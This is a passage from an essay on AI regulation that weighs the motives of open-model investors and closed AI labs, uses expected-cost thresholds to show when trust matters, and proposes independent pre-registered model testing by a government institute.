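Suppose a rule would cost society $10 billion, and would prevent $100 billion in expected harm if the risk is serious and nothing if it is negligible. The rule is worth having if the chance that the risk is serious is above 10%. Someone deciding on the rule might put that chance at 28% if they believe the investor, 30% if they ignore everyone, or 41% if they give more weight to the more reliable warner. All three estimates justify the rule. If it cost $35 billion, the threshold would be 35% and only the last estimate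 would justify it, so the decision would depend on whom they trust. Much of the argument over motives may therefore matter only for expensive rules, such as a ban, and not for cheap ones, such as a requirement to test.

Anthropic and a16z could have perfectly opposed motives and still both leave out something that matters to everyone else. Some people with a great deal at stake have nobody paid to speak for them. Most of the people a pandemic would kill live outside the United States and have no vote in its elections. Future patients who might benefit from research with open models and scientists at small institutions in poor countries are also unrepresented. Companies on both sides claim to speak for these people only when it suits them.

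### When a motive critique is useful

A speaker's interest is a good guide to what they might have left out. A reader who knows that the signatories of the July letter build, sell or use open models has a reason to look for risks they skipped, such as biology. The same method works on Amodei's reply. In the body of Anthropic's statement, he explains why open models are harder to control, but doesn't mention that users also get around the safeguards on closed models or that a thief could steal those models' weights. Andreessen raised the possibility of theft in 2024, when he compared OpenAI's security to Swiss cheese. He had an obvious reason to look for weaknesses in closed labs and offered no proof of any theft, but it was a fair subject to raise.

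Khosla then agreed that the leading AI companies needed better protection and that the government should both provide and require it. That was a real concession from a large investor in one of those companies, although Confino notes that he also said development should not slow down. A concession deserves more weight the more it goes against the interests of the person making it. By that standard, OpenAI's and Google's signatures on the July letter deserve rather little. Techdirt reports that neither company signed at first, and that both signed days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence. They may have agreed with the whole letter, but by then refusing to sign would also have hurt them.

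People who warn about the risk can also make concessions that hurt their own case. Alexander, who belongs to the AI safety movement, urges its members to admit openly when a policy they support would incidentally damage open models. Opponents could quote such an admission against the advocate who made it, which is why it would have some credibility.

When omissions and concessions don't settle the question, a conflict of interest is a reason to ask for tests that neither side controls. Amodei writes that whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", and the signatories of the July letter praised rigorous evaluation. The two sides could still disagree about who designs the tests and what happens to a model that fails. A government institute could let each side propose tests before anyone sees a result, run them on open and closed models,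 and publish the scores without the dangerous details. This would partly make up for the secrecy, because legislators could rely on results they aren't allowed to inspect.

The institute could also ask each side to write down beforehand what result would change its mind. If an investor can't name a result that would make it call the risk serious, its reassurances have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the legislator can disregard them. The same applies to warnings from anyone who can't name a result that would reassure them.
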